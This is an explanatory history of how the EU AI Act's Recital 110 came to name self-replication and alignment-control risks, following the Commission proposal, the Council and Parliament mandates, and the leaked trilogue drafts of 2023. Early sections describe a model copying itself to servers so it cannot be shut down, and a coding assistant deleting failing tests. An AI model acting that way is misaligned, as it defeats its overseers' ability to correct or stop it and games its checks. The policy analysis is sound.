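# How self-replication and alignment-control risks entered the EU AI Act in the 2023 trilogues

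## The AI Act, the trilogues and the wording in question

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers most AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. It opens with numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that give the reasons for its rules. Recital 110 concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The risks it lists include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

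Neither phrase appeared in the bill that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021, which had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings in the second half of 2023. The resulting law included a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, and Recital 110 is among the stated reasons for them.

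### What the two phrases mean

The European Commission's online text of Recital 110 has three long sentences. The first covers broad harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health or democratic processes, and the spread of illegal or false content. The second covers factors that make such harms more likely, including a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The third lists eight more specific concerns, which the drafters attribute to unnamed international approaches. The phrases on self-replication and alignment control both come from this list. The other six items are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; bias; disinformation and loss of privacy; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

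Self-replication means that a model makes working copies of itself on other computers. A trained model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it, and engineers routinely copy such files between machines. To do this on its own, a model would have to get hold of its own file, find a computer with enough memory and processing power, move the file there and start it running. This could make the model harder to control, because a program can be shut down only if somebody knows where it is running and has authority over the machine. Switching off the original would not stop a copy running on a server that the developer cannot identify. Training other models raises a related problem, because the new model may lack the safeguards that developers built into the old one, and perhaps nobody has checked what it learned.

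Alignment with human intent is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users mean it to do. Developers train a model on examples and reward outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so the behaviour that earns a high score can differ from what they intended. For example, a coding assistant told to make all the tests pass might delete the tests that fail, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. The programmer will probably notice and fix this. The worry behind the recital's phrase is that a larger or better hidden gap of the same kind could arise in a system that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop, a situation researchers call loss of control.

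The word "unintended" separates the alignment risk, that a model does damage nobody wanted, from deliberate misuse, which appears in the same item of the list. Self-replication can be deliberate too, since a criminal could order an obedient model to copy itself. Misalignment can also occur without self-replication, as a badly misaligned model might never leave its server. The two phrases belong together because a misaligned model is the kind people most need to be able to switch off, and copying itself would prevent that.

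### How an EU law is made

The articles of an EU law set out what a company must do, from what date, and which authority can penalise it for failing. According to the British government's notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, recitals state why the legislators made the law and are not substantive provisions, though a reader can consult them for the law's purpose when its wording is ambiguous. Recital 110 therefore does not, by itself, oblige any developer to test a model for self-replication.

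Recitals and articles go through the same procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, in which the national governments sit, must then agree on an identical version. The EU treaties allow up to three readings, but the two institutions usually finish at the first because they negotiate informally before they vote. They do this in trilogues, which are meetings between representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission that the treaties do not mention. Del Monte (2025) traces trilogues to the early 1990s in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, and counts 973 of them in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, when Parliament and Council settled 86 per cent of proposals at first reading.

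Each side enters the talks with a negotiating mandate. Parliament's mandate can be a committee report, either as written or as amended by the full chamber. The Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Parliament's team works under a rapporteur, the member who steers the bill, and includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. To go beyond its mandate, it must return for permission to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors.

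The Commission has no vote in the trilogues, and its official role is to help Parliament and the Council reconcile their positions. But Del Monte cites one expert's view, from 2020, that it often acts as a committed negotiator and defends its own draft. Any attempt to trace a phrase in a compromise therefore has to consider all three institutions as possible sources.

The negotiators work from a four-column document. Three columns hold the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the fourth holds the evolving compromise text. Civil servants and political advisers settle much of this text in technical meetings, and the politicians negotiate the rest. The line between technical and political matters is vague. Until they agree on the whole text, negotiators can reopen points that seem settled.

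The steps after the trilogues were public, but they mostly confirmed the deal. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of AI laws in the EU, China and the United States, dates the provisional agreement on the AI Act to 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. On 2 February 2024, the Council promised by letter to approve the result if Parliament adopted it. According to the Council of the European Union's information note on the vote, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Parliament passed the whole deal on 13 March 2024 as a single compromise amendment, number 808, and nobody tabled another. The text replaced everything that Parliament had adopted in June 2023. Members could have tried to change individual passages, but as Del Monte explains, any successful amendment would have forced a new negotiation with the Council. The Council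 approved the text on 21 May 2024. Because both votes were on the whole package, they don't show what any member or government thought of Recital 110.

### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* of 21 April 2021 treated AI much as EU law treats products. Its stated aim was to address the risks of specific uses of AI, which it divided into four levels. The bill would ban uses in the top level, such as social scoring. Most of its duties applied to the second level, high-risk uses. Some other uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, carried only a duty to tell people that they were dealing with a machine or with artificial content. The rest were minimal risk.

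A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already had to pass an independent check before sale, or it could be a stand-alone system for a use listed in the bill's third annex. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met those requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider would carry out the assessment itself. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, describes these rules as an adaptation of EU product safety law.

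The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the bill stated that, in line with product safety legislation, a system's classification as high-risk depended on its "intended purpose" and not only on the function it performed. The provider defined that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software sold to employers for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, while a similar program sold as a writing aid would not.

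This method is sensible for the products legislators had in mind. A toy or an X-ray machine has a known use, and its dangers follow largely from that use. The method also keeps the burden off harmless software, as the Commission wanted. But it has no obvious place for the risks in the two phrases of Recital 110. No provider offers a model for the purpose of copying itself, and misalignment is by definition a departure from what the provider intends. These risks depend on what a model can do and tends to do, regardless of its stated purpose. The bill's human oversight provisions covered high-risk systems in their particular uses, and a general-purpose model need not be a high-risk system.

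To keep up with new technology, the bill let the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses, within areas that the law had fixed in advance. But the Commission could not have used this power to bring in a model with no particular use.

### ChatGPT and the missing rules

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months it had millions of users. They could ask it for a poem, a computer program, a letter to a landlord or an opinion on a job applicant. OpenAI had not designed it for any one of these uses, so asking what it was designed for, as the Commission's scheme required, gave no useful answer.

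Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, cite the bill's heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of its shortcomings. Maastricht University's *AI-assisted consumer* (2023) lists three weaknesses in the bill's treatment of ChatGPT: it left out general-purpose systems, it put obligations on the wrong parties, and its transparency rules were unclear or weak. As an example of misplaced obligations, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to answer for the quality of training data it has never seen, while the company that trained the model might have no obligations under the bill.

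Member states were already debating general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed, according to *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), from the regulatory news service MLex. Volpicelli (2023), in Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, wrote that ChatGPT had sent Europe's rule-makers back to the drawing board. The dates favour MLex's account, because the Council adopted its position, which included provisions on such systems, only six days after ChatGPT's release. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, write that the Council took ChatGPT and similar applications into account, but their footnote dates the Council's text to 25 November 2022, five days before the public release. The gap in the law therefore predated ChatGPT, though ChatGPT made it politically harder to leave open.

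Even so, the lead politicians were slow to act. Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) found the word "chatbot" only once in the Commission's 108-page bill. In February 2023 Tudorache told Reuters that the law would not go deeply into generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. On 2 March Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, told a parliamentary hearing that ChatGPT was one specific application among many to come and that he saw no need for a new proposal. By mid-April the members of Parliament drafting its position had changed course, and in 11 days they worked out new provisions on foundation models, as they then called general-purpose models.

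Fear of losing control of AI was part of the public debate that month, but it is harder to find in the drafting. On 17 April the dozen members working on the law signed an open letter that partly agreed with an existential-risk warning issued by an organisation backed by Elon Musk, and they called for a summit on controlling advanced AI. On the same day Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Reuters reports cross-party support for that measure, and the other requirements it describes concern transparency and quality. Tudorache had earlier told Reuters that he feared Big Brother more than the Terminator.

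### Evidence about a closed negotiation

The trilogues that followed left no agreed minutes. EU institutions have long defended what they call their "space to think", and Leino-Sandberg (2022), in *Transparency and Trilogues*, had to rely on interviews with participants to describe how such talks work. Outsiders have a right to request documents, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that trilogues are part of the legislative procedure and that an institution may refuse access to the working tables only case by case and with a proper justification. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry in October 2023, during the AI Act talks, and concluded that the Council and Commission were applying the exceptions to public access too broadly.

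The history of Recital 110 has to be pieced together from partial records. Parliament's mandate and the Council's position on the AI Act are both public. They show what each side wanted at the start and help to date wording that appears only in the final text. Much of the evidence for the bargaining in between comes from leaked drafts, tables and non-papers, the unofficial position papers that governments circulate during negotiations. A leaked draft can date a phrase to a particular week. But leakers choose what to release and when, and a leaked proposal may never have had much support.

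The Council marks many of its working documents LIMITE, which restricts them to internal use, but some later become public. One example is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text on the AI Act that the Council presidency sent to national delegations in November 2021. It is marked LIMITE but is now on the Council's public website. Such papers are more reliable than leaks as evidence of what the presidency put to the governments, but they often omit which government asked for a change. In an inquiry that began in 2017, the Ombudsman criticised the Council for failing to record this.

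The remaining method is to compare the recital with earlier documents and look for shared wording. A long, unusual phrase that appears in both is good evidence of borrowing or a common source, though it doesn't show which official did the copying.

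## Published mandates: what Parliament and Council asked for before the talks

The Council and Parliament both published the positions they took into the trilogues, so their wording is easier to establish than anything that followed. The Council wanted to extend some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and settle the details later. Parliament wanted new duties for foundation models, including a duty to make them correctable. Its amendments to the recitals do not mention models that copy themselves.

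### The Council's general approach

The Council calls its agreed position a general approach. Member-state officials negotiated the one on the AI Act for about 19 months in a telecommunications working party, under four successive presidencies. In May 2022 the French presidency circulated a draft with three new articles on general-purpose AI, Articles 4a to 4c. In that draft, the Council still defined general-purpose systems by what their provider intended them to do, as the Commission had done for every other system.

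The Czech presidency wrote several more versions over the summer and autumn. On 18 November 2022 Coreper agreed unanimously to send the last of them to ministers without changes, according to the Council's cover note. The ministers adopted it on 6 December.

According to the cover note, the governments were concerned that a company might build general-purpose technology into another system that turns out to be high-risk. For example, an image-recognition program with no particular use could end up in a medical device. Article 4b(1) would therefore apply certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as components of them, as quoted by ALLAI (2023), a Dutch AI policy organisation.

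The requirements for high-risk systems still depended on an intended purpose. Under Article 4b(6) of the Council's text, providers of general-purpose systems were to read each mention of intended purpose as the system's possible use in a high-risk system. The Council thus kept the Commission's product-safety method but applied it to possible uses instead of the declared one.

The requirements would have applied to general-purpose systems only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules made under powers in the main law, specifying how they should apply. Before adopting it, the Commission would have had to consult, carry out a detailed impact assessment, and consider technical feasibility, the market and the chain of companies involved. Under Article 4b(5), the Commission could also have set terms for cooperation between providers of general-purpose systems and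 the companies that build high-risk systems on them, especially on what information the general-purpose providers must share.

The Council said it chose this arrangement so that the member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. The governments showed the same wish when they limited the Commission's freedom to write technical specifications for high-risk and general-purpose systems. Waiting also had a practical justification, since nobody had yet tested how rules for a recruitment tool or a medical device would work for a system with thousands of uses. But waiting meant that the December 2022 position settled very little about what a developer would have to do. ALLAI argued that general-purpose systems needed a separate status and should meet a higher standard.

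The Council's scheme had much the same gap as the Commission's bill on the risks in Recital 110, because its rules applied to a general-purpose system only if somebody might use it for a high-risk purpose.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, after a debate the day before. The result was 499 votes in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The minutes of the sitting, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that the chamber then agreed to Tudorache's request to send the matter back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. The vote therefore opened the trilogues and left Parliament's first reading unfinished.

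In its adopted amendments, the European Parliament (2023) defined a foundation model as a model trained on "broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. It separately defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in and adapt to many applications for which nobody specifically designed it. A foundation model is the trained core from which a company can build a general-purpose system, among other things. Recital 60e adds that a single model can be reused in countless later systems.

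The definition depends on how developers make the model, not on its intended purpose. In Recital 60g, Parliament explained that it left out simpler models that serve a narrower set of applications because they are easier to interpret, "which makes their behaviour less unpredictable". Unpredictable behaviour is a property of the model and exists before any customer has chosen a use, so Parliament's position was much closer than the Council's to the kind of risk that Recital 110 later named.

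A third definition covered "large training runs", meaning the production of a powerful model with computing resources above "a very high threshold". The definition gave no figure for the threshold, and Parliament did not make size a condition for being a foundation model. Parliament's text therefore contained the idea of using computing power to identify the most capable models before the negotiators discussed a tiered approach.

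The duties for providers of foundation models were in Article 28b, and Recital 60g lists what Parliament wanted from them:

- **Risk.** Providers would assess possible risks and harms and reduce them through suitable design, testing and analysis.
- **Data.** They would put data governance measures in place, including an assessment of bias.
- **Technical design.** They would ensure appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity".
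- **Environment.** They would comply with environmental standards.
- **Information.** They would prepare the technical documentation that companies building on the model need to meet their own obligations.

Recital 69 adds registration in an EU database that anyone could search for free. A provider offering a model as an online service would also have to cooperate with its business customers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them what they needed to comply on their own. Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the law, but explicitly not foundation models.

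Parliament considered it premature to require independent checks of foundation models before sale, because expertise was lacking and methods for outside audits were still being developed. In Recital 60h it relied instead on internal assessments by the developers, using methods such as model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The assessments should include extensive testing by appropriate means, "such as by the involvement of independent evaluators". Because the words "such as" make outside evaluators an example of good practice, a developer could have argued that it had met the standard by other means.

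Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had generated the content, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The European Parliament's official summary lists only these duties under its heading on general-purpose AI. Public summaries naturally focus on what readers will recognise, and ChatGPT was the obvious example. Still, the omission of the other duties fits Reuters' account of the April drafting.

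Parliament stated that none of this made foundation models high-risk systems. But under Recital 80a, national authorities could start a joint investigation if a foundation model presented a risk likely to affect at least 45 million people (about a tenth of the EU's population) in more than one member state. Parliament did not specify what kind of harm it expected.

A phrase in one institution's mandate may have originated elsewhere. Parliament's recital listing the duties, for example, opens with a sentence almost identical to one in the French presidency's draft of May 2022. Both refer to the "nature and complexity of the value chain" and call it "essential to clarify the role of actors" in developing AI systems. Parliament's drafters probably took the sentence from the Council's paper, unless both took it from a third source.

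### Replication, alignment and control in Parliament's text

An early version of Recital 110 would most likely be among Parliament's amendments to the recitals. The table shows the results of a search for five terms in those amendments and in the amendments to Articles 1 to 21.

| Term | Where it occurs | Meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Nowhere | None |
| Alignment | Recitals 27 and 61d | Consistency between EU laws, or with rules abroad |
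| Corrigibility | Recital 60g and Article 7(2)(ga) | A property of foundation models and of AI systems |
| Autonomy | Several places, including Recital 6 and Article 3(1) | A system's independence from people, or a person's own freedom |
| Control | Many places, including Recitals 6a and 60h and Article 4a | Human control over AI, but also control between companies, border control and other ordinary uses |

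Parliament's recitals of June 2023 also contain nothing about models training other models, or about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So Recital 110's more specific list of dangers did not come from them, although some of its subjects, such as bias and privacy, appear throughout Parliament's text.

The idea behind alignment does appear in Parliament's definition of an AI system. Parliament defined it as a system that can work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and added in Recital 6 that these may differ from the system's intended purpose in a given context. For example, a video service might intend its recommendation system to help people find films they like, while the system's actual objective is to keep them watching. This is close to the gap between intention and behaviour that worries alignment researchers. But Parliament included the sentence to explain what counts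 as an AI system, and did not describe the difference as a danger or attach any duty to it. The point may not have originated with Parliament, which had also said that the definition should follow the work of international organisations.

Recital 6a comes closer to a warning. In it, Parliament wrote that the law should address new risks from "delegating control to AI systems", especially systems that can evolve after release, and that many such systems are hard to understand, monitor and trace. But the consequences it drew, though serious, concern accountability and explanation rather than software escaping human control. For example, a customer who is refused a loan has trouble challenging the decision if the bank cannot explain why its software made it.

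Parliament's recitals on foundation models use the word "control" in two senses. Recital 60g says that a company building on somebody else's model has no control over how it was developed, which creates an imbalance of power. Recital 60h is about the developer's control over the model itself, and says that internal assessments should focus on "developing sufficient technical understanding and control over the model", along with managing foreseeable risks. This is probably the closest that Parliament's recitals come to the control wording in Recital 110. It assumes that a developer might lack control over its own model, but does not describe what could go wrong as a result.

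Corrigibility is the most specialised of the five terms. In ordinary English, something is corrigible if people can correct it. AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for a system that does not resist when its operators try to change it or shut it down. Parliament did not define the term in its amendments to the law's list of definitions. In the ordinary sense, it would require a developer to be able to repair faults, for instance by retraining a model that gives dangerous medical advice. The narrower sense would also require some assurance that the model would not interfere with the repair. The word appears between interpretability and safety in a list of technical properties, which makes the narrower sense plausible but not certain.

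It appears again in Article 7, which covers the Commission's power to change the list of high-risk uses. Parliament wanted the Commission to consider whether effective technical means existed for the "control, reliability and corrigibility" of a system, how autonomously the system acted, and what it could do in general, "independent of its intended purpose". Parliament also removed the rule that confined new entries to areas fixed in advance. These changes loosened the Commission's original method considerably, though the result would still have been a list of areas and uses.

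Parliament's Recital 60g included corrigibility among the requirements that the law itself was to impose on foundation models. In this respect Parliament asked for more than Recital 110 later provided. The final recital does not mention corrigibility, but lists unintended control problems as a risk. Corrigibility is related to that risk but does not rule it out, because a corrigible model can still do something its developers never intended, even though they can then fix it.

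In April 2023 the drafting members published an open letter calling for a summit on controlling advanced AI. Two months later Parliament adopted requirements on corrigibility and a definition of large training runs. Both fit the concerns in the letter, which may explain the word "corrigibility". But they also fit a more ordinary wish for reliable software and for a way to identify very large projects, and the amendments do not mention the letter.

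### Control over high-risk systems

The Commission's 2021 proposal already addressed human control of high-risk systems. Recital 48, on human oversight, called for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, and for systems that respond to their human operator. Parliament left this recital unchanged. The first requirement makes sense only if someone thought a system might override its constraints, so the concern predates the 2023 negotiations.

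The corresponding duties are in Article 14, which required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Parliament added that the system should come to a halt "in a safe state", which is sensible for a machine that could injure someone if it lost power halfway through a movement. Parliament also added an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or, judged by the state of the art, harm performance. The same example supports the exception for increased risks, but the one for performance is harder to defend, since stopping a system usually harms its performance.

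The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits. Parliament asked for sufficient understanding, which is more realistic for systems whose workings it had described as opaque, but it also wanted overseers to have the training, support and authority to do the job.

These provisions require the provider of a particular product to give its human operators certain means of control, whatever the cause of a problem. The operators would use the same button for a broken sensor, bad data or their own mistake. The provisions do not identify a risk that comes from the model itself. They also rely on the operator being able to find and reach the system, which is a reasonable assumption in a hospital or a factory but not for a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

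Article 14 also applied only to high-risk systems, and Parliament had said that foundation models were not high-risk systems as such. If a company built a foundation model into a high-risk product, these rules would apply to the product. To cover other AI, Parliament proposed general principles in Article 4a, under which everyone subject to the law should make their "best efforts" to keep AI under appropriate human control and oversight. Providers of foundation models would put the principles into practice through Articles 28 to 28b. Parliament therefore addressed control of the model itself through the requirements on testing and corrigibility.

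### Requests and reasons

By June 2023 Parliament wanted developers to understand, control and be able to correct their foundation models, so control over the model was already up for negotiation when the trilogues began. Parliament's recitals did not mention self-replication, so that wording probably originated later, although it could have come from an older document that Parliament's drafters had not used.

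The reasons for these requests are harder to find in the mandates. Parliament printed its amendments beside the Commission's text without naming the member or adviser who suggested the wording. Its recitals give reasons that several political groups could accept, such as the unpredictability of foundation models, but they may omit what mattered most to any one group. The vote is even less informative, because the 499 members who voted in favour could have included some who cared only about copyright and others who feared losing control of advanced AI.

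## Leaked drafts and position papers: tiered rules and the push for self-regulation

In October 2023 the negotiators began to look for a compromise between the two mandates. They discussed a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter duties for the most capable ones. This approach seemed to have broad support by the end of the month, but in November France, Germany and Italy opposed it and asked for self-regulation instead.

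The leaks, lobbying papers and press reports from these weeks cover the argument over duties fairly well but contain much less about the dangers those duties were meant to address. Neither the Council presidency's main paper of October nor the three governments' reply in November refers to a model that copies itself.

### Two tiers, then three

The Commission raised the idea of tiered rules orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. It wanted developers of all foundation models to follow some good practices, such as documentation, source verification and testing. Developers of models with "significant impact" would have further obligations, perhaps evaluation or red-teaming by outsiders. One Commission official said that the threshold was not yet clear, and another said that size could be a criterion. The account in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation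 models* (2023) is third-hand. Unnamed officials spoke to the French news service Contexte, a consultancy's newsletter quoted Contexte, and Open Future, a think tank, quoted the newsletter. The account gives no indication of which risks the Commission had in mind.

The outline is still probably right, because it fits the Spanish presidency's paper of 17 October, written two weeks later. That paper was marked LIMITE, but the Council of the European Union has since made it public. A dated repost of Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) shows that the Brussels news outlet had the paper within a day. Euractiv described possible "landing zones" for a deal, the presidency's own term, so this leak was accurate.

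The presidency proposed three tiers:

| Tier | What it would cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model and its training, evaluate it against standard benchmarks, inform the companies that build on it and let them test it |
| Very capable foundation models | Models that go beyond the state of the art and that nobody may fully understand yet | The duties above, plus regular outside red-teaming, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and compliance checks by independent auditors |
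| General-purpose systems at scale | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (both figures provisional) | Outside red-teaming and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

Because there were no good tests of capability yet, the presidency suggested identifying second-tier models by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to notify a new AI Office, and the law would presume the model to be very capable. The developer could try to rebut this in the notification. In exceptional cases the Office could also place a model below the threshold in the second tier, for instance after an investigation prompted by scientists. The presidency had in mind a threshold matching the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, and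 it wanted to adjust this as models became more efficient. It acknowledged that the method came from very recent research on language models alone.

The paper contains no number for the threshold. Kutterer (2024) writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the thresholds debated in the trilogues ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, so the choice would largely decide whether the strict tier covered many models or almost none.

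The presidency named risks to life or public health at large, and damage to democratic processes through mass disinformation, as examples of systemic risk. It linked them to "emergent capabilities that are not yet fully understood", meaning abilities that appear in a model without anyone having planned them. It came closest to Recital 110 in saying that safeguards for general-purpose systems should prevent illegal or harmful output, including through "misuse or autonomous use". That covers a system that acts without a person directing it, but the concern is its output, not whether people can still correct it or shut it down. The presidency proposed no duty equivalent to Parliament's corrigibility requirement.

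The AI Office would enforce the new rules across the EU. It could demand documents, send in independent auditors and, as a last resort, suspend a model. The presidency also wanted the office to help with international work on testing, and mentioned a British proposal for an AI safety testing framework. The drafters were therefore already aware of discussions outside the EU in mid-October.

### Objections to measuring compute

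The European AI Forum and three German AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, rejected the presidency's compute threshold for defining a very capable model in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (24 October 2023). They argued that compute showed only that a model might be large and had no other correlation with its capabilities, which is too strong a claim. They also defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the threshold concerned the total number of operations in a training run.

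Google made a better case the same month in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It accepted that bigger models tend to be more capable if the design, training method and data stay the same, but said that these constantly change. Developers had learned to get the same performance from less compute, and small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. Kutterer likewise expects any compute threshold to become less useful over time. This weakness matters for self-replication because a small model could learn the relevant skills from a large one and stay below the threshold.

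Another of Google's arguments is less damaging to the compute threshold. Google observed that if two models were trained with equal compute, one with carefully checked data and constant safety testing would be much safer than one without. But the threshold was only supposed to select models for closer examination, and a careful developer would have little to fear from the red-teamers. Google preferred to select models by their performance in tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It conceded that nobody had yet established such tests for AI, which was why the presidency had turned to compute.

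Google had a stronger case when it complained that the negotiators had not clearly defined the risks they wanted to address. The presidency's paper had given only a few examples. Recital 110 later listed many more, although there is no evidence that Google's complaint prompted this.

The European AI Forum was open to tiered rules. It accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. Developers who published their models and the accompanying risk information would have no further duties. Those who kept their models closed would face outside red-teaming before release, independent audits afterwards, and a duty to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones. Aleph Alpha therefore backed fairly demanding rules for closed models weeks before the German government rejected any such rules.

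The forum's statement also uses the word "replication", but in its ordinary scientific sense. The forum asks developers to document a model's "replication components", the details of code and training that others need to reproduce the work. Anyone searching for the origins of Recital 110 has to distinguish this sense from self-replication.

### From apparent agreement to a first draft

Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress on foundation models at the trilogue of 24 October. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, wrote that an agreement on tiers initially seemed likely and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. The strict duties would mainly have affected the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2023), wrote that the negotiators still had to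 define "high impact" models, their new name for the upper tier, and that Parliament's representatives opposed a management fee to finance the AI Office.

The negotiators had agreed on a direction at most, and the governments had not yet authorised the presidency to commit them to it. In its paper of 17 October, the presidency had listed foundation models among the topics for political guidance, not among the subjects to settle that evening. It had offered no legal wording on them and had asked the governments for "early feedback". It planned to draft a text afterwards and then ask Coreper for a revised mandate before the trilogue of 6 December. So when three governments objected in November, they were not going back on a Council position.

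The presidency circulated its first draft of the duties in early November. Taylor Wessing dates it to 5 November, while Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) dates the proposals on supervision to 7 November. There may have been two papers, or 7 November may be when the press found out, since Euractiv revealed the draft duties that day.

Under the proposals on supervision, only the Commission would investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model developers, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could require a developer to give it access to the model. High-impact models would also undergo adversarial evaluation, which is similar to red-teaming. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that there would be a scientific panel, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an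 example of a model subject to specific obligations. These reports focus on duties and powers, so they are of little help in dating the wording on risks.

According to Euractiv, the offices of Parliament's two rapporteurs sent other members a reaction to the draft on 8 November, for discussion the next day. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* describes the reaction as four preliminary criteria, with firm thresholds, for identifying high-impact models. The rapporteurs had evidently accepted the presidency's scheme and were now working out which models would count as high-impact.

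### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

In the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, the day of the members' discussion, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. A technical meeting between the institutions broke down the next day. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) cites the outlet's 10 November report that the whole law was now at risk. In that account, France was the first to oppose the rules, and Germany and Italy then supported it.

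The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the text. Time was also short because Parliament would soon break for the 2024 elections. The negotiators still planned another technical meeting for 14 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

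The details of the meetings on 9 and 10 November come largely from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. Their main claim has other support, since Agence Europe also reported that France, Germany and other states opposed the tiers, and the three governments soon put their views in writing. The anonymous accounts are a weaker guide to who persuaded whom and how many other governments privately agreed. An official who wanted to save the tiers had reason to present the objection as the work of one stubborn government, and an official from one of the three had reason to exaggerate the support for it.

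The most quoted remark from the dispute also came from an unnamed source. "This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv after the three governments' paper leaked. Readers cannot tell whether the official was close to the rapporteurs or had any part in the talks. Spain's state secretary for AI, Carme Artigas, spoke under her own name and was much calmer. IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations around foundational models continue* (2023) reports that she thought negotiators should be open to changing the rules for foundation models as long as they kept the transparency requirements.

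### The three governments' non-paper

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page non-paper from Italy, France and Germany, caused the outcry. Journalists had it by 18 November. The three governments welcomed the Act in general and asked for a distinction between foundation models and the general-purpose systems that companies build on them. They accepted that the law could regulate the systems. For the models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach, and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

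The governments proposed requiring every developer of a foundation model to draw up and publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The contents would follow best practice among developers. As examples, the governments listed the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would be able to report breaches to this body, which would publish suspected violations.

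There would be no sanctions at first. They could be introduced only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, and only after an observation period, an analysis and an impact assessment. Because even these sanctions would concern only transparency, a developer could publish an honest model card showing that its model was dangerous and still release the model without incurring them.

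Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asks how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it, and describes the proposal as lofty principles without any external check. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the governance body could have checked the cards and publicly embarrassed developers. But unlike the presidency's AI Office, it could not have made anyone change a model or delay its release.

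Press summaries made the proposal sound weaker still. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relied on Reuters, described voluntary rules that would bind the companies that signed up to them, but the non-paper itself requires developers to publish a card for every foundation model. According to the article, the governments objected to tiers partly because they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if strict rules applied only to large ones. This objection is odd, since tiers would have spared those smaller firms most of the work. The governments may also have expected their own companies to reach the upper tier before long.

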